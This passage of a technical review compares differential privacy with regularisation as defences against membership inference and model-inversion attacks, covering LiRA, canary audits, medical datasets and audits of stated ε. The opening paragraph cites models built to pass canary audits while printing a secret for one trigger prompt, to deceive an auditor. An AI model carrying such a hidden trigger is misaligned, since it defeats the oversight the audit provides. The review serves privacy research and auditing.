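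A secret can be easy to extract even when its exposure is low. Exposure depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the canary in its usual context. Che and colleagues built models of over a billion parameters that pass standard tests of this kind and still print the secret word for word in response to one special prompt. Doing so requires a trainer who controls the training run and wants to deceive the auditor, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. But a hospital that receives a model from an outside supplier cannot rely on a clean canary test to show that the model holds no patient records.

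## Direct comparisons on classifiers

The most direct comparisons of differential privacy, at several values of ε, with an L2 penalty or dropout used classifiers, not generators. In most of them, ordinary regularisation resisted membership attacks about as well as DP-SGD and left the model more accurate. But most of the attacks were weak, and some of the private models were poorly tuned. A classifier also has much less to memorise than a generator, so applying these results to generators needs a separate argument.

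### What an attacker sees in a classifier

For each input, a classifier returns a confidence vector, which gives one probability per class. The crudest membership attack, the gap attack, labels a record a member if the classifier gets its class right. When half the candidates are members, its success rate is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

If a network classifies 98% of its training images and 67% of new images correctly, the gap attack is right 65.5% of the time.

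Most of the studies below used two slightly better attacks. In the loss-threshold attack, the attacker labels a record a member if the model's loss on it is below a cut-off, such as the average loss on the training set. In the attack-network method, the attacker trains a small network to recognise the confidence vectors of members, usually using a reference model.

Researchers often report the attacker's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Random guessing gives 0 and a perfect attack gives 1. For the gap attack, the advantage equals the difference between training and test accuracy.

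### One network under both defences

Lomurno and Matteucci (2022), in *On the utility and protection of optimization with differential privacy*, trained the same small image classifier with each defence on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes). They compared DP-SGD at ε = 2, 4 and 8, with δ = 10^-5, against an L2 penalty on the last layer only, 20% dropout between all the layers with weights, and L2 and dropout together. A software tool ran a threshold attack and an attack network on each model and kept the better result. The table gives test accuracy followed by the attack's AUC.

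| Training | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Training time on CIFAR-10 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.664 / 0.689 | 0.992 / 0.738 | 0.900 / 0.642 | 73 |
| DP, ε = 8 | 0.536 / 0.536 | 0.968 / 0.583 | 0.829 / 0.549 | 2,897 |
| DP, ε = 4 | 0.538 / 0.545 | 0.963 / 0.598 | 0.823 / 0.564 | 2,923 |
| DP, ε = 2 | 0.518 / 0.527 | 0.942 / 0.585 | 0.820 / 0.541 | 3,030 |
| L2 penalty | 0.649 / 0.619 | 0.991 / 0.567 | 0.896 / 0.564 | 69 |
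| Dropout, 20% | 0.692 / 0.571 | 0.996 / 0.614 | 0.890 / 0.552 | 67 |
| L2 and dropout | 0.648 / 0.551 | 0.994 / 0.555 | 0.879 / 0.575 | 70 |

On CIFAR-10, DP at ε = 2 gave the best protection but reduced accuracy by 14.6 percentage points. Dropout removed about 60% of the attack's advantage over guessing and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. On Fashion-MNIST, dropout and DP protected equally well against the attack. On MNIST, the attack's AUC was slightly lower with the L2 penalty than with any of the private models.

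Small differences in this table mean little. On all three datasets the attack did better at ε = 4 than at ε = 8, although the model at ε = 4 has the stronger privacy guarantee. Differences of 0.015 can evidently arise by chance, and the L2 penalty's lead over DP on MNIST is about that size. The accuracy differences on CIFAR-10 are far too large to be due to chance.

In Lomurno and Matteucci's experiments, DP-SGD took 40 to 50 times as long as ordinary training. Much of the slowdown came from their software settings, which processed each image's gradient separately to get the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that DP-SGD took only two and a half times as long on diffusion models.

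### Model inversion on images the network never saw

Lomurno and Matteucci also found that DP made model inversion easier, while the L2 penalty made it much harder. Their attacker passes images through the trained classifier, records the values at one layer, and trains a second network to reconstruct the images from those values. An attacker with a copy of the model can choose any layer, while one without a copy has only the confidence vector.

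When the attacker worked from the confidence vector, the reconstruction error was 16% to 18% lower for the DP models than for the undefended one, which helped the attacker. The error was 74% higher with the L2 penalty and about the same with dropout. When the attacker worked from the first layer, DP changed the error by less than 3%, while dropout raised it by 22%.

Lomurno and Matteucci count this as a flaw in differential privacy, but they report the error only on test images, which the classifier had never seen. The error therefore measures how much of any image is preserved as it passes through the network. It does not measure what the network remembers about a training record, which would require comparing the errors on training and test images. Differential privacy hides whether a record was in the training data, and it gives no guarantee about images that someone later feeds to the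 finished model.

The likely explanation is how confident the models are. An undefended classifier tends to assign nearly all the probability to one class, so its output reveals little about the image beyond that class. A private classifier is usually less confident, and an output such as 60% cat, 25% dog and 10% deer contains more detail. The L2 penalty on the last layer pushes all the probabilities closer together, which makes the differences between images harder to detect. This protection is local to the output. With the L2 penalty, the attack's error from the third pooling layer, two layers before the output, was 11.5% lower than without a defence, so an attacker with the model's weights could use that layer instead.

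### More contests that regularisation won

In *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference*, Liu, Oya and Kerschbaum (2021) asked how the comparison changes when the developer can stop training at any point. They took a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and trained it further on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They recorded accuracy and the attacker's error rate after each of 15 passes through the data, and averaged the results over ten runs.

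At any given pass through the training data, more noise in DP-SGD meant less leakage and lower accuracy. But against a loss-threshold attack, stopping earlier without noise gave a better combination of leakage and accuracy. The best DP-SGD setting used clipping without noise, which has no finite ε. This bears on a question left open by the canary experiments of Carlini and colleagues, who never tried clipping alone. However, the noise levels tested were tiny, giving ε between about 7,000 and 186,000, so none of these private models had a meaningful privacy guarantee.

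Liu and colleagues also compared an L2 penalty, 60% dropout before the last layer, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss. At the end of training, SAM leaked the most and dropout the least. But over the whole course of training, SAM gave the best accuracy for a given level of leakage.

On the easier CIFAR-10, they could use ε = 3. The private model was about 86% accurate and the attack did no better than guessing, although the guarantee alone would allow an attacker to be right more than 95% of the time. SAM still did better than DP-SGD, with clipping added where they wanted lower accuracy.

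Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, tested a wider range of budgets, from ε = 0.1 to a target of 1,000, on census records (Adult), MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without a defence, their CIFAR-10 network was 67% accurate on new images and the attacker's advantage was 0.64. With 25% dropout and an L2 penalty, accuracy rose to 72% and the advantage fell to 0.10. DP at ε = 8 gave a similar advantage of 0.09, but accuracy fell to 44%. They argue that a budget this loose gives no meaningful guarantee, so DP-SGD should be judged by experiment like any other way of adding noise, and that it does worse than regularisation on that basis.

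Chandrinos, Loi and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of L2 Regularization in Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, compared five strengths of L2 penalty with a private version of the Adam optimiser, averaging results over five runs. On CIFAR-10, the private model reached 59.7% accuracy, with an attacker's advantage of 2.0 percentage points. An L2 penalty of λ = 0.003 gave about the same advantage and 67.8% accuracy. On a set of toxic and harmless tweets, a mild penalty raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.5% and reduced the advantage from 8.2 points to 1.5. DP reduced the advantage further, to 0.25 points, but accuracy was only 78.6%. Adding the penalty to the private models gave little or no further protection. The paper does not state ε, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy is lost for a particular privacy guarantee.

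*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) reports a similar result on shopping records. DP at ε = 2.38 reduced the attack AUC to 0.504, and a fairly strong L2 penalty reduced it almost as far, with much better accuracy and a shorter training time.

### What these attacks measured

Chandrinos and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the attacker's advantage and the difference between training and test accuracy. They take this as evidence that overfitting makes a model vulnerable, but the correlation would also be high if their attack detected little except overfitting. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, the difference in accuracy was 8.6 points and the advantage was 9.25. With the strongest penalty, they were 0.6 and 1.2. At every setting, the attack beat the crude gap attack by less than 1.5 points. An L2 penalty narrows the average difference between training and test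 performance, so it will always look effective against an attack that depends on that average.

The results of Blanco-Justicia and colleagues have a different problem. They ran each attack on all the records, on each class, and on the correctly and the incorrectly classified records separately, and reported the highest advantage. Some of these groups are tiny. Their undefended MNIST network misclassified only 0.14% of its training digits, fewer than a hundred images. The highest of many noisy figures will usually be well above zero, even if the model leaks nothing.

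At ε = 0.1, differential privacy caps the attack's average advantage, over all records or any one class, at about 0.06. For models trained at this ε, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues report 0.08 on the census records, 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.20 on MNIST. Advantages of this size therefore probably come from chance or from selecting records by the model's own mistakes. Nearly all the results for strong regularisation fall in the same range. Both defences reduced the attack's advantage to the level of noise, so the experiment cannot show which leaks less.

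Liu and colleagues also examined outliers, which they define as records that the attack classified correctly in all ten runs. DP-SGD left more outliers among members than SAM did, and fewer among non-members. They call this a serious privacy problem, because being recognised as a member is usually worse than being recognised as a non-member. But roughly 40% to 90% of the records met their definition, so it does not identify unusual people. An attack that labels nearly every record a member will classify nearly all members correctly in every run, and almost no non-members, however little the model leaks. When Liu and colleagues averaged the results across members and non-members, the difference between the methods largely disappeared.

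### Regularisers that helped the attacker

Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested eight regularisers against both the loss-threshold attack and an attack network. For each regulariser, they chose the strength that protected best within a fixed limit on accuracy loss. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results when the limit was 5% of the original accuracy of 81.9%. All figures are changes relative to the undefended model, for which the two attacks had advantages of 36% and 19%.

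| Regulariser | Accuracy | Advantage, loss threshold | Advantage, attack network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | −3.7% | −93% | −73% |
| Distillation | −2.4% | −78% | −100% |
| Spatial dropout, 25% | −0.6% | −60% | −36% |
| Label smoothing | +1.2% | −31% | +34% |
| Dropout, 50% | −3.4% | −28% | −17% |
| Early stopping | −3.4% | −25% | −21% |
| Noise on the images | −4.2% | −22% | −18% |
| Weight decay | +1.0% | −17% | +36% |

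Distillation trains a second network on the softened predictions of a first. Spatial dropout switches off whole feature maps instead of single units. Label smoothing trains the network towards, say, 99% confidence in the right class instead of 100%.

Weight decay and label smoothing made the network more accurate on new images but also made the attack network more successful. Kaya and colleagues suggest that a network trained with label smoothing overfits to the smoothed labels, which gives its confidence vectors on training images a recognisable pattern. A stronger weight decay (λ = 0.1) reduced the advantages of both attacks, by 81% and 92%, but accuracy fell by 13%, so a developer who tunes the penalty for accuracy would choose the weaker one.

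On Fashion-MNIST, DP-SGD did worse than several of the regularisers. At ε of about 3,000, it reduced the loss-threshold attack's advantage by 82% and accuracy by 4.1%, while distillation reduced the advantage by 95% and accuracy by 2.9%. Even at ε = 0.15, DP-SGD reduced the advantage by only 93%, and accuracy fell by 17%.

Kaya and colleagues then tested whether the models that withstood both attacks still responded differently to their training images. They altered each image in tiny steps until the network was as confident of the image's class as it was for a typical training image, and recorded how much alteration that took. Training images needed less than new ones. The difference was 55% for the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 22% after distillation, although distillation had reduced the loss-threshold attack's advantage to 5%. On CIFAR-100, weight decay left the difference unchanged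 at 86%.

DP-SGD also left a large difference at ε between about 2 and 200, even though the attack's advantage was only around 1%. The difference shrank when ε fell below 2. This is some of the best evidence in these studies that a small ε gives protection that does not show up in a standard attack's results. But the measure is not an attack, and strong weight decay also reduced the difference to 1% on Fashion-MNIST.

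Dropout can also make membership inference attacks more successful. *The Influence of Dropout on Membership Inference in Differentially Private Models* (Galinkin, 2021) compares small networks trained with and without 50% dropout, and with and without DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the attack's success rate from 54.8% to 60.2% without DP and from 53.6% to 60.0% with it. On MNIST, the rate rose from 58.8% to 64.6% without DP and from 56.7% to 58.6% with it.

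Galinkin's explanation is that dropout makes a network's confidence more realistic, so the network is less confident about images it has not seen. This is plausible, but the significance test (p = 0.015) appears to compare only eight numbers, four with dropout and four without, and a two-sided version would give about 0.03. Training also stopped early, and the networks classified only about half the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Dropout had little overfitting to remove and made the undefended network less accurate, whereas the networks of Blanco-Justicia and colleagues had fitted 98% of their training images before dropout helped them.

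### Attackers with less access, and with more

An attacker can identify training images well even if the model reveals only its predicted class. The attacker alters a candidate image little by little until the prediction changes. Training images tend to lie further from the boundary between classes, so they need more alteration. With about 2,500 queries per image, this attack works as well as those that use the whole confidence vector.

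In tests of this attack on networks trained on only 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, even the gap attack was still right at least 60% of the time with most regularisers. Only DP-SGD and a very strong L2 penalty reduced leakage consistently, including for the 2% of images least like the others, and both made the network much less accurate. The DP budgets ran from 10 to 250, so the formal guarantee was again almost meaningless. DP-SGD on top of pre-trained layers gave the best balance of accuracy and privacy, and dropout gave the best balance when there was no pre-training.

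Shifting the training images by a few pixels raised accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the usual attacks. But an attacker who submitted shifted copies of each candidate image did better than before, because the network had learned to recognise those copies too. Leakage therefore rose even though the network overfitted less to the original images.

An attacker who has the model's weights can train a similar network on her own data and look for features that the target network relies on more than hers does. If a celebrity wears sunglasses in 30% of the training photographs but in only 10% of photographs generally, a network that associates sunglasses with that person reveals information about its training set. Dropout made little difference to this attack on most of nine datasets. A loose DP budget was no more reliable. At ε = 16, private networks trained on small sets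 of breast cancer records, diabetes records and faces leaked more than the same networks with dropout, and were less accurate. At ε = 0.25, the attack's accuracy never exceeded 53.5%.

Dropout and a mild L2 penalty defend well against the weakest attacks, which use average confidence, but less well against stronger attacks that use anything more specific. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025), which tests an attacker who has no examples of some classes, also found weight decay less effective than DP.

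### How well the private models were tuned

Regularisation's lead in accuracy depends heavily on how researchers set up DP-SGD. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues reached 44% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, and Lomurno and Matteucci reached 54%. Yet the first paper's survey lists 73% at ε = 8 for the 2016 work that introduced DP-SGD for deep networks. That work pre-trained its first layers on public images.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' results also suggest that privacy noise was not the main problem. When they weakened the noise until hardly any was left (ε of about 480), accuracy was still only 50%, against 67% without DP. That gap is about three-quarters of the loss at ε = 8. Clipping, the learning rate and the fixed number of passes, which they carried over from the non-private model, are likelier causes. Lomurno and Matteucci also trained their private models for the number of passes that suited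 the undefended one, but they tuned the learning rate separately.

Pre-training closes most of the accuracy gap between DP and regularisation. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on top of frozen layers pre-trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was 81.7% with DP at ε = 8 and 84.3% with 25% dropout and an L2 penalty, and the attacker's advantage was 0.13 in both cases. Losing 2.6 points is a modest sacrifice for a formal guarantee, but the guarantee is weak at ε = 8. At ε = 1, where it is meaningful, accuracy was 79.1%.

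### What carries over to generators

An ε of 1 limits a membership attack on a diffusion model exactly as it does on a classifier, because the guarantee of differential privacy depends on the training procedure and not on what the model produces. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) groups regularisation with the defences that work in practice but lack formal guarantees. The only evidence for regularisation is experimental, and the results depend on the kind of model.

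Most generators don't predict labels or return confidence vectors, so the gap attack and the attacks on predicted classes have no direct equivalent. The loss-threshold attack does have one, because a diffusion model's error in predicting noise corresponds to the classifier's loss. The warning about weak attacks therefore applies in full, as Pang and colleagues showed with their gradient attack on diffusion models.

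A classifier can also discard most of each record, because sorting an image into one of ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits of information about it. A generator trained on the same CIFAR-10 image has to model all 3,072 of its colour values, including details that appear in no other image. It therefore has more to memorise, and regularisation has more to suppress. In the extreme case, the canary experiments, an L2 penalty did not change the exposure.

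Overfitting usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on new images, which is how developers judge its quality, so regularisation with a moderate dropout rate can improve both accuracy and privacy. The FID score for image generators, by contrast, does not detect memorisation, since exact copies of the training images have the right statistics. The L2 penalty that Guo and colleagues tested on diffusion models reduced leakage but also made the images worse.

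Finally, none of the comparisons on classifiers tested whether a model outputs whole training records in ordinary use. A classifier returns a few probabilities, but a hospital's diffusion model may return a real patient's scan to someone who only asked for artificial ones. Lomurno and Matteucci's inversion experiment comes closest, but its attacker starts from what the network computes about an image that somebody has already fed into it. Average membership scores can't replace such a test, because a few fully exposed records barely change them.

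## Audits of the most exposed records

A few fully exposed records barely change an average, so some researchers test the most exposed records separately. They rank defences differently from researchers who average over all records. In one such audit, DP-SGD protected the most exposed records better than five defences without guarantees, at similar accuracy, even though its ε was too large to guarantee anything. Other researchers reply that a well-regularised model gives a realistic attacker little reliable information. Much of the dispute is about whether to judge a defence by the risk to the most exposed people or by the average risk.

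### How an average hides a complete leak

Suppose a hospital's defence fully exposes one of its 1,000 training patients and perfectly protects the other 999. An attacker who recognises the exposed patient with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of 0.5005, where guessing alone gives 0.5. Her true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% also barely reveals the leak. It is 0.2%, compared with 0.1% from guessing, because she finds the exposed patient and, by luck, about one of the others. If the hospital adds 9,000 well-protected patients, this rate falls to 0.11%, although the exposed patient is no safer.

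In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) use the term "name and shame" for an extreme case of uneven exposure, an algorithm that outputs only whether one particular person is in the data. They showed that ordinary models have a milder form of this problem, using 20,000 undefended image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their attack identified 4% of a typical model's training images. They then scored each image separately across all the models, with its own threshold. The attack identified the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it and wrongly flagged it in at most 0.1% of the others.

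The most exposed images included people labelled "truck", a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings. According to Feldman's theory, an accurate model has to memorise atypical records like these.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The attack in these experiments was the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. Against a classifier, it has six steps:

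1. Collect data similar to the target model's and train many reference models on random halves of it, so that about half of them have seen any given record.
2. Run each reference model on the record, note its confidence p in the correct class, and convert this to the score ln(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
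4. Compute the same score from the target model.
5. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve. This is the likelihood ratio.
6. Label the record a member if the ratio is above a threshold chosen to keep false positives rare.

Suppose reference models trained on an unusual scan give it an average score of 6 and those trained without it give it an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A score of 5 from the target model is then about 55 times as likely if the scan was in its training data as if it was not. For a typical scan the averages might be 6 and 5.8, and a score of 6 would be only 1.02 times as likely, which is almost no evidence. The attacker therefore also learns which records she can judge with confidence.

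An auditor can attack a generator by replacing the confidence score used for classifiers with a diffusion model's error in predicting noise, or with the probability a language model gives a text. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, by Najeeb Jebreel, Mona Khalil and colleagues, reports that training 256 reference models for a small CIFAR-10 classifier took 29 hours, compared with seven minutes for the target model.

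### Five defences under a stronger test

Aerni and colleagues used LiRA to re-examine five defences without formal privacy guarantees. None is a plain L2 penalty or dropout, but the first two of the five, like those methods, work by making the model fit its records less confidently.

- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level.
- HAMP trains the model to be less confident, and then publishes random confidence values that keep only the order of the classes.
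- SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on their predictions. For each record, it uses only predictions from models that never saw that record.
- Data-free distillation trains a model on the private images, uses it to build a generator of synthetic images, and trains the final model on the synthetic images alone.
- Self-supervised learning learns image features without labels and then fits a simple classifier to them. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

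Training 20,000 models for each defence would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used canaries that mimic the most exposed records. They trained 64 models per defence, each on a random half of the 500 canaries and all of the other 49,500 images. The default canary was an image with a random wrong label, which a model can fit only by memorising it. On undefended models, these canaries were about as exposed as the single most exposed image. Attacks on the 500 most exposed real images had a true positive rate of only 63%.

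Aerni and colleagues then adapted the canaries and attacks to each defence. Self-supervised learning does not use labels while it learns features, so they used ImageNet pictures unlike those in CIFAR-10 as canaries. SELENA provably leaks nothing to an attacker who queries it only on the target record, but a wrong label can still reach the final model through a duplicate of that record. For SELENA, they therefore mislabelled images that had a duplicate in the data. HAMP scrambles the confidence values that LiRA needs, so they checked instead whether the model correctly classified 18 shifted or flipped versions of each image.

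The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Ordinary images, standard LiRA | Canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
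| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 10^8 | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for more accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

For most of the defences, the standard test understated the leakage by a factor of ten or more. Data-free distillation looked the safest of the five on ordinary images but was the second worst on canaries. This is a concern for hospitals that hope to share artificial scans, because the final model in that method is not trained on real images but still reveals who was in the data.

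At a similar accuracy of about 88%, DP-SGD exposed 2.7% of the canaries, while HAMP, the best of the other defences, exposed 28.5%. Aerni and colleagues had tuned DP-SGD for accuracy with recent training techniques and accepted an ε too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. None of the original papers on the five defences had compared them with a DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy, and in most of the classifier comparisons that regularisation won, the private models were even less accurate.

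DP-SGD loses its advantage as accuracy rises. At 91.8% accuracy it exposed 63.2% of the canaries, more than SELENA did at 92.9%. SELENA's figure understates its leakage, though, because the attack works only when the canary's duplicate is also in the training data, which was true half the time. When Aerni and colleagues always included the duplicate, the attack was almost perfect. None of the methods they tried appears to protect the oddest images at 92% accuracy, which is consistent with Feldman's theory.

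The experiments cover only classifiers trained on one dataset of small images. The protection at ε above 10^8 also may not hold against attacks that are not yet known. A well-chosen canary defeated DP-SGD with very slight noise when Gemma 3 1B was fine-tuned.

### The case that the risk is overstated

Jebreel and colleagues argue that standard tests of LiRA exaggerate the danger because they target overfitted models and give the attacker information that a real one would not have. They first trained models in the usual way, with mild weight decay and a few random alterations to the images. To limit overfitting, they then applied standard measures, doubling the weight decay and adding 10% dropout and more alterations for images, or 50% dropout for the shopping records in Purchase-100. Finally, they took networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them with 25% dropout.

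The table gives the true positive rate of the strongest version of LiRA at a false positive rate of 0.1%, followed by test accuracy.

| Dataset | Usual training | More regularisation | Regularisation and pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% / 93.6% | 3.5% / 94.1% | 0.8% / 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.8% / 69.3% | 3.1% / 68.2% | 2.4% / 83.6% |
| Purchase-100 | 4.5% / 94.9% | 0.8% / 93.2% | not tested |

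Their conclusion that this protection does not reduce accuracy is true with pre-training. Without pre-training, accuracy fell by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on Purchase-100, which are small losses compared with those DP-SGD usually causes.

Jebreel and colleagues also measured precision, the share of the people an attacker labels as members who really are members. If a fraction π of the candidates are members,

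precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Membership inference on the regularised CIFAR-10 model has a true positive rate of 3.5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If half the candidates are members of the training set, as in most experiments, precision is 97%. If 1% are members, precision is 26%, or about 8% with pre-training.

A stricter threshold raises precision, but the attacker has to choose it from her reference models because she does not know how the target model scores its own members. Jebreel and colleagues set thresholds this way for a false positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate on the regularised CIFAR-10 models averaged 0.033%. When 1% of candidates were members, standard LiRA's precision was 95% after usual training, 67% with more regularisation and 49% with pre-training. A variant that assumes the same spread of scores for every record reached 93%, 80% and 59%.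 At 59% precision, an accused patient can plausibly deny having been in the study, but the attacker has still raised her estimate from 1% to more than half. Jebreel and colleagues accept that moderate precision does not remove the risk.

They also repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds. Only 7.6% of the images that LiRA flagged in any run were flagged in all 12. They take this as evidence that exposure depends partly on chance in training, not only on the record. The strict threshold probably explains some of the instability. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, none of the 25,000 non-members can be wrongly flagged, so a single odd image can set the threshold. The ranking of images by exposure was much more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs.

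### Records that stay exposed without overfitting

Each of the same 12 runs used 128 models trained with a given image and 128 trained without it. Of the 50,000 images, 401 showed evidence of serious exposure in at least one run, meaning that LiRA flagged the image in at least half the models trained with it and in none of the others. No image met that standard in all 12 runs.

*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) examines which records remain vulnerable in models that do not overfit. These records are often outliers within their class, such as noisy or hard-to-classify images. The model's internal representations of them lie far from the class average, and it tends to base its predictions on irrelevant parts of the image.

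Knolle and colleagues found the same pattern in medical data. They used seven clinical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, heart traces and emergency-department records. For each one they trained 200 small diagnostic networks on random halves of the patients. They used weight decay, kept the version of each network that did best on unseen data, and altered the training images at random. For each record they then calculated

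AUC of the record = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the score in networks trained with the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the corresponding values in networks trained without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The unusual scan in the LiRA example has an AUC of 0.998 and the typical scan 0.56. Each patient's score is the highest among their records, because identifying one record is enough.

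Every dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients who were not apparent from the overall AUC. Some had scores close to 1, which chance does not explain. With 200 networks, the estimate for a record that leaks nothing has a standard error of about 0.04, so even the highest of several hundred thousand such estimates would be about 0.7.

Larger networks exposed many more patients. On 16,523 skin photographs, the smallest network exposed no one at an AUC of 0.95 or more. A larger one exposed 1 patient in 10,000, and a large network pre-trained on 14 million ordinary photographs exposed 1 in 10. Knolle and colleagues reused the weight decay and learning rate chosen for the smallest network, so better tuning might have reduced that last figure.

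Small groups were often over-represented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency-department data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared there more than twice as often as expected. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer appeared nearly 13 times as often as expected, although the networks were trained only to predict breast density.

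Differential privacy reduced the exposure of the patients at risk, and smaller values of ε reduced it more. At ε = 1, some patients still scored above the limit for a single record because they had contributed several records. Knolle and colleagues recommend calculating ε per patient.

### Where the two camps disagree

Both groups distrust the overall AUC, and both have found outliers that remain exposed in well-regularised models. They disagree on whether pre-training reduces leakage. It did so on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on the skin data the pre-trained network exposed the most patients. The studies used different datasets, networks and measures, so only an experiment that holds these fixed could settle the disagreement.

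Studies disagree on whether differential privacy (DP) is needed once a model generalises well. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that it may not be, but they trained no private models. Aerni and colleagues trained private models but did not test a well-tuned combination of dropout, weight decay and image alterations. Knolle and colleagues come closest to comparing such a combination with DP, because they measured the same patients' exposure under weight decay and under DP.

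The rest of the dispute is about whose risk matters. Jebreel and colleagues consider an attacker who searches a large population, and ask how many of the attacker's accusations are correct. Knolle and colleagues ask what happens to a particular patient. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

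The rarity of members among candidates protects ordinary records much better than exposed ones. Suppose 1% of candidates are members and the attack's false positive rate is 0.1%. If the attack detects a record 4% of the time when it is a member, a positive result is correct 29% of the time. If it detects the record 99.9% of the time, a positive result is correct 91% of the time. A hospital that promises privacy to each of its patients should therefore judge a defence by how well it protects exposed records.

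### Turning an attack into a lower bound on ε

Audits can also check a stated ε, because an attack that does better than ε allows proves that the stated value is wrong. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2026), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Choose a canary and train many models, some with it and some without.
2. Attack each model and count the false positive rate α and the false negative rate β, the share of members that the attack misses.
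3. Replace both rates with the upper ends of their confidence intervals, to allow for luck.
4. Calculate the smallest ε consistent with them:

ε ≥ max{ln((1 − α − δ)/β), ln((1 − β − δ)/α), 0}

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, and the attack flags 400 of the first group and 10 of the second. The raw rates give a lower bound on ε of ln(0.4/0.01), or about 3.7. Using 95% confidence intervals lowers the bound to about 3.0, so a developer who stated an ε of 2 has made a mistake. If the stated ε was 8, the audit has found no violation, but it has not shown that the true value is as low as 3. Even a perfect attack on these 2,000 models could prove only that ε is at least about 5.6.

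### Why measured leakage is usually below ε

DP-SGD's accounting assumes an attacker who sees every training step, but most real attackers see only the finished model. Audits that give the attacker every step can measure a privacy loss that matches the stated ε. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, estimated how much weaker the attack is when the attacker sees only the finished model.

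One analysis assumes that the loss is linear, so a record's gradient never changes. A canary that enters each of T steps with probability q then moves the finished model by about qT clipping norms in the direction of its gradient. The accumulated noise has a standard deviation of σ√T clipping norms, where σ is the noise multiplier. With T = 2,500, q = 0.01 and σ = 1.1, the canary moves the model by 25 clipping norms and the noise has a standard deviation of 55, so the best possible attack on the finished model is right only about 59% of the time.

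Steinke and colleagues compared this estimate with an audit of Gemma 2, a Google language model they had fine-tuned on dialogues. Their canaries were word fragments that never occur in the dialogues. Perplexity measures a model's error on text, and lower is better.

| Batch size | Stated ε | ε from the linear estimate | Measured ε | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 24.3 |
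| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 24.2 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 24.8 |

The stated ε more than tripled, while the measured leakage and the quality of the model hardly changed. Image classifiers gave similar results, with a measured ε of 1.6 to 1.8 for stated values from 8 to 14. Better canaries might reveal more leakage, especially for language models, for which Steinke and colleagues did not try to find the best ones.

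The linear estimate is not a guarantee. Steinke and colleagues constructed an artificial dataset that makes the finished model store a trace of every step, and an audit then reached the full stated ε. An L2 penalty can also slightly increase leakage, because it shrinks the noise from earlier steps along with the canary's trace. In a three-step example with a linear loss, the exact ε of the finished model was 2.22 without a penalty, 2.27 with a moderate one, and 2.18 with one strong enough to erase all earlier steps.

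The stated ε is therefore a poor guide to which of two models leaks more. Models with the same ε can also leak different amounts, as the comparisons of private GANs with diffusion models and of LoRA with full fine-tuning showed. Different combinations of batch size, noise and number of steps can give the same ε but leave different traces in the finished model, and the kind of model affects how much of those traces an attacker can detect.

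### When the stated ε is too low

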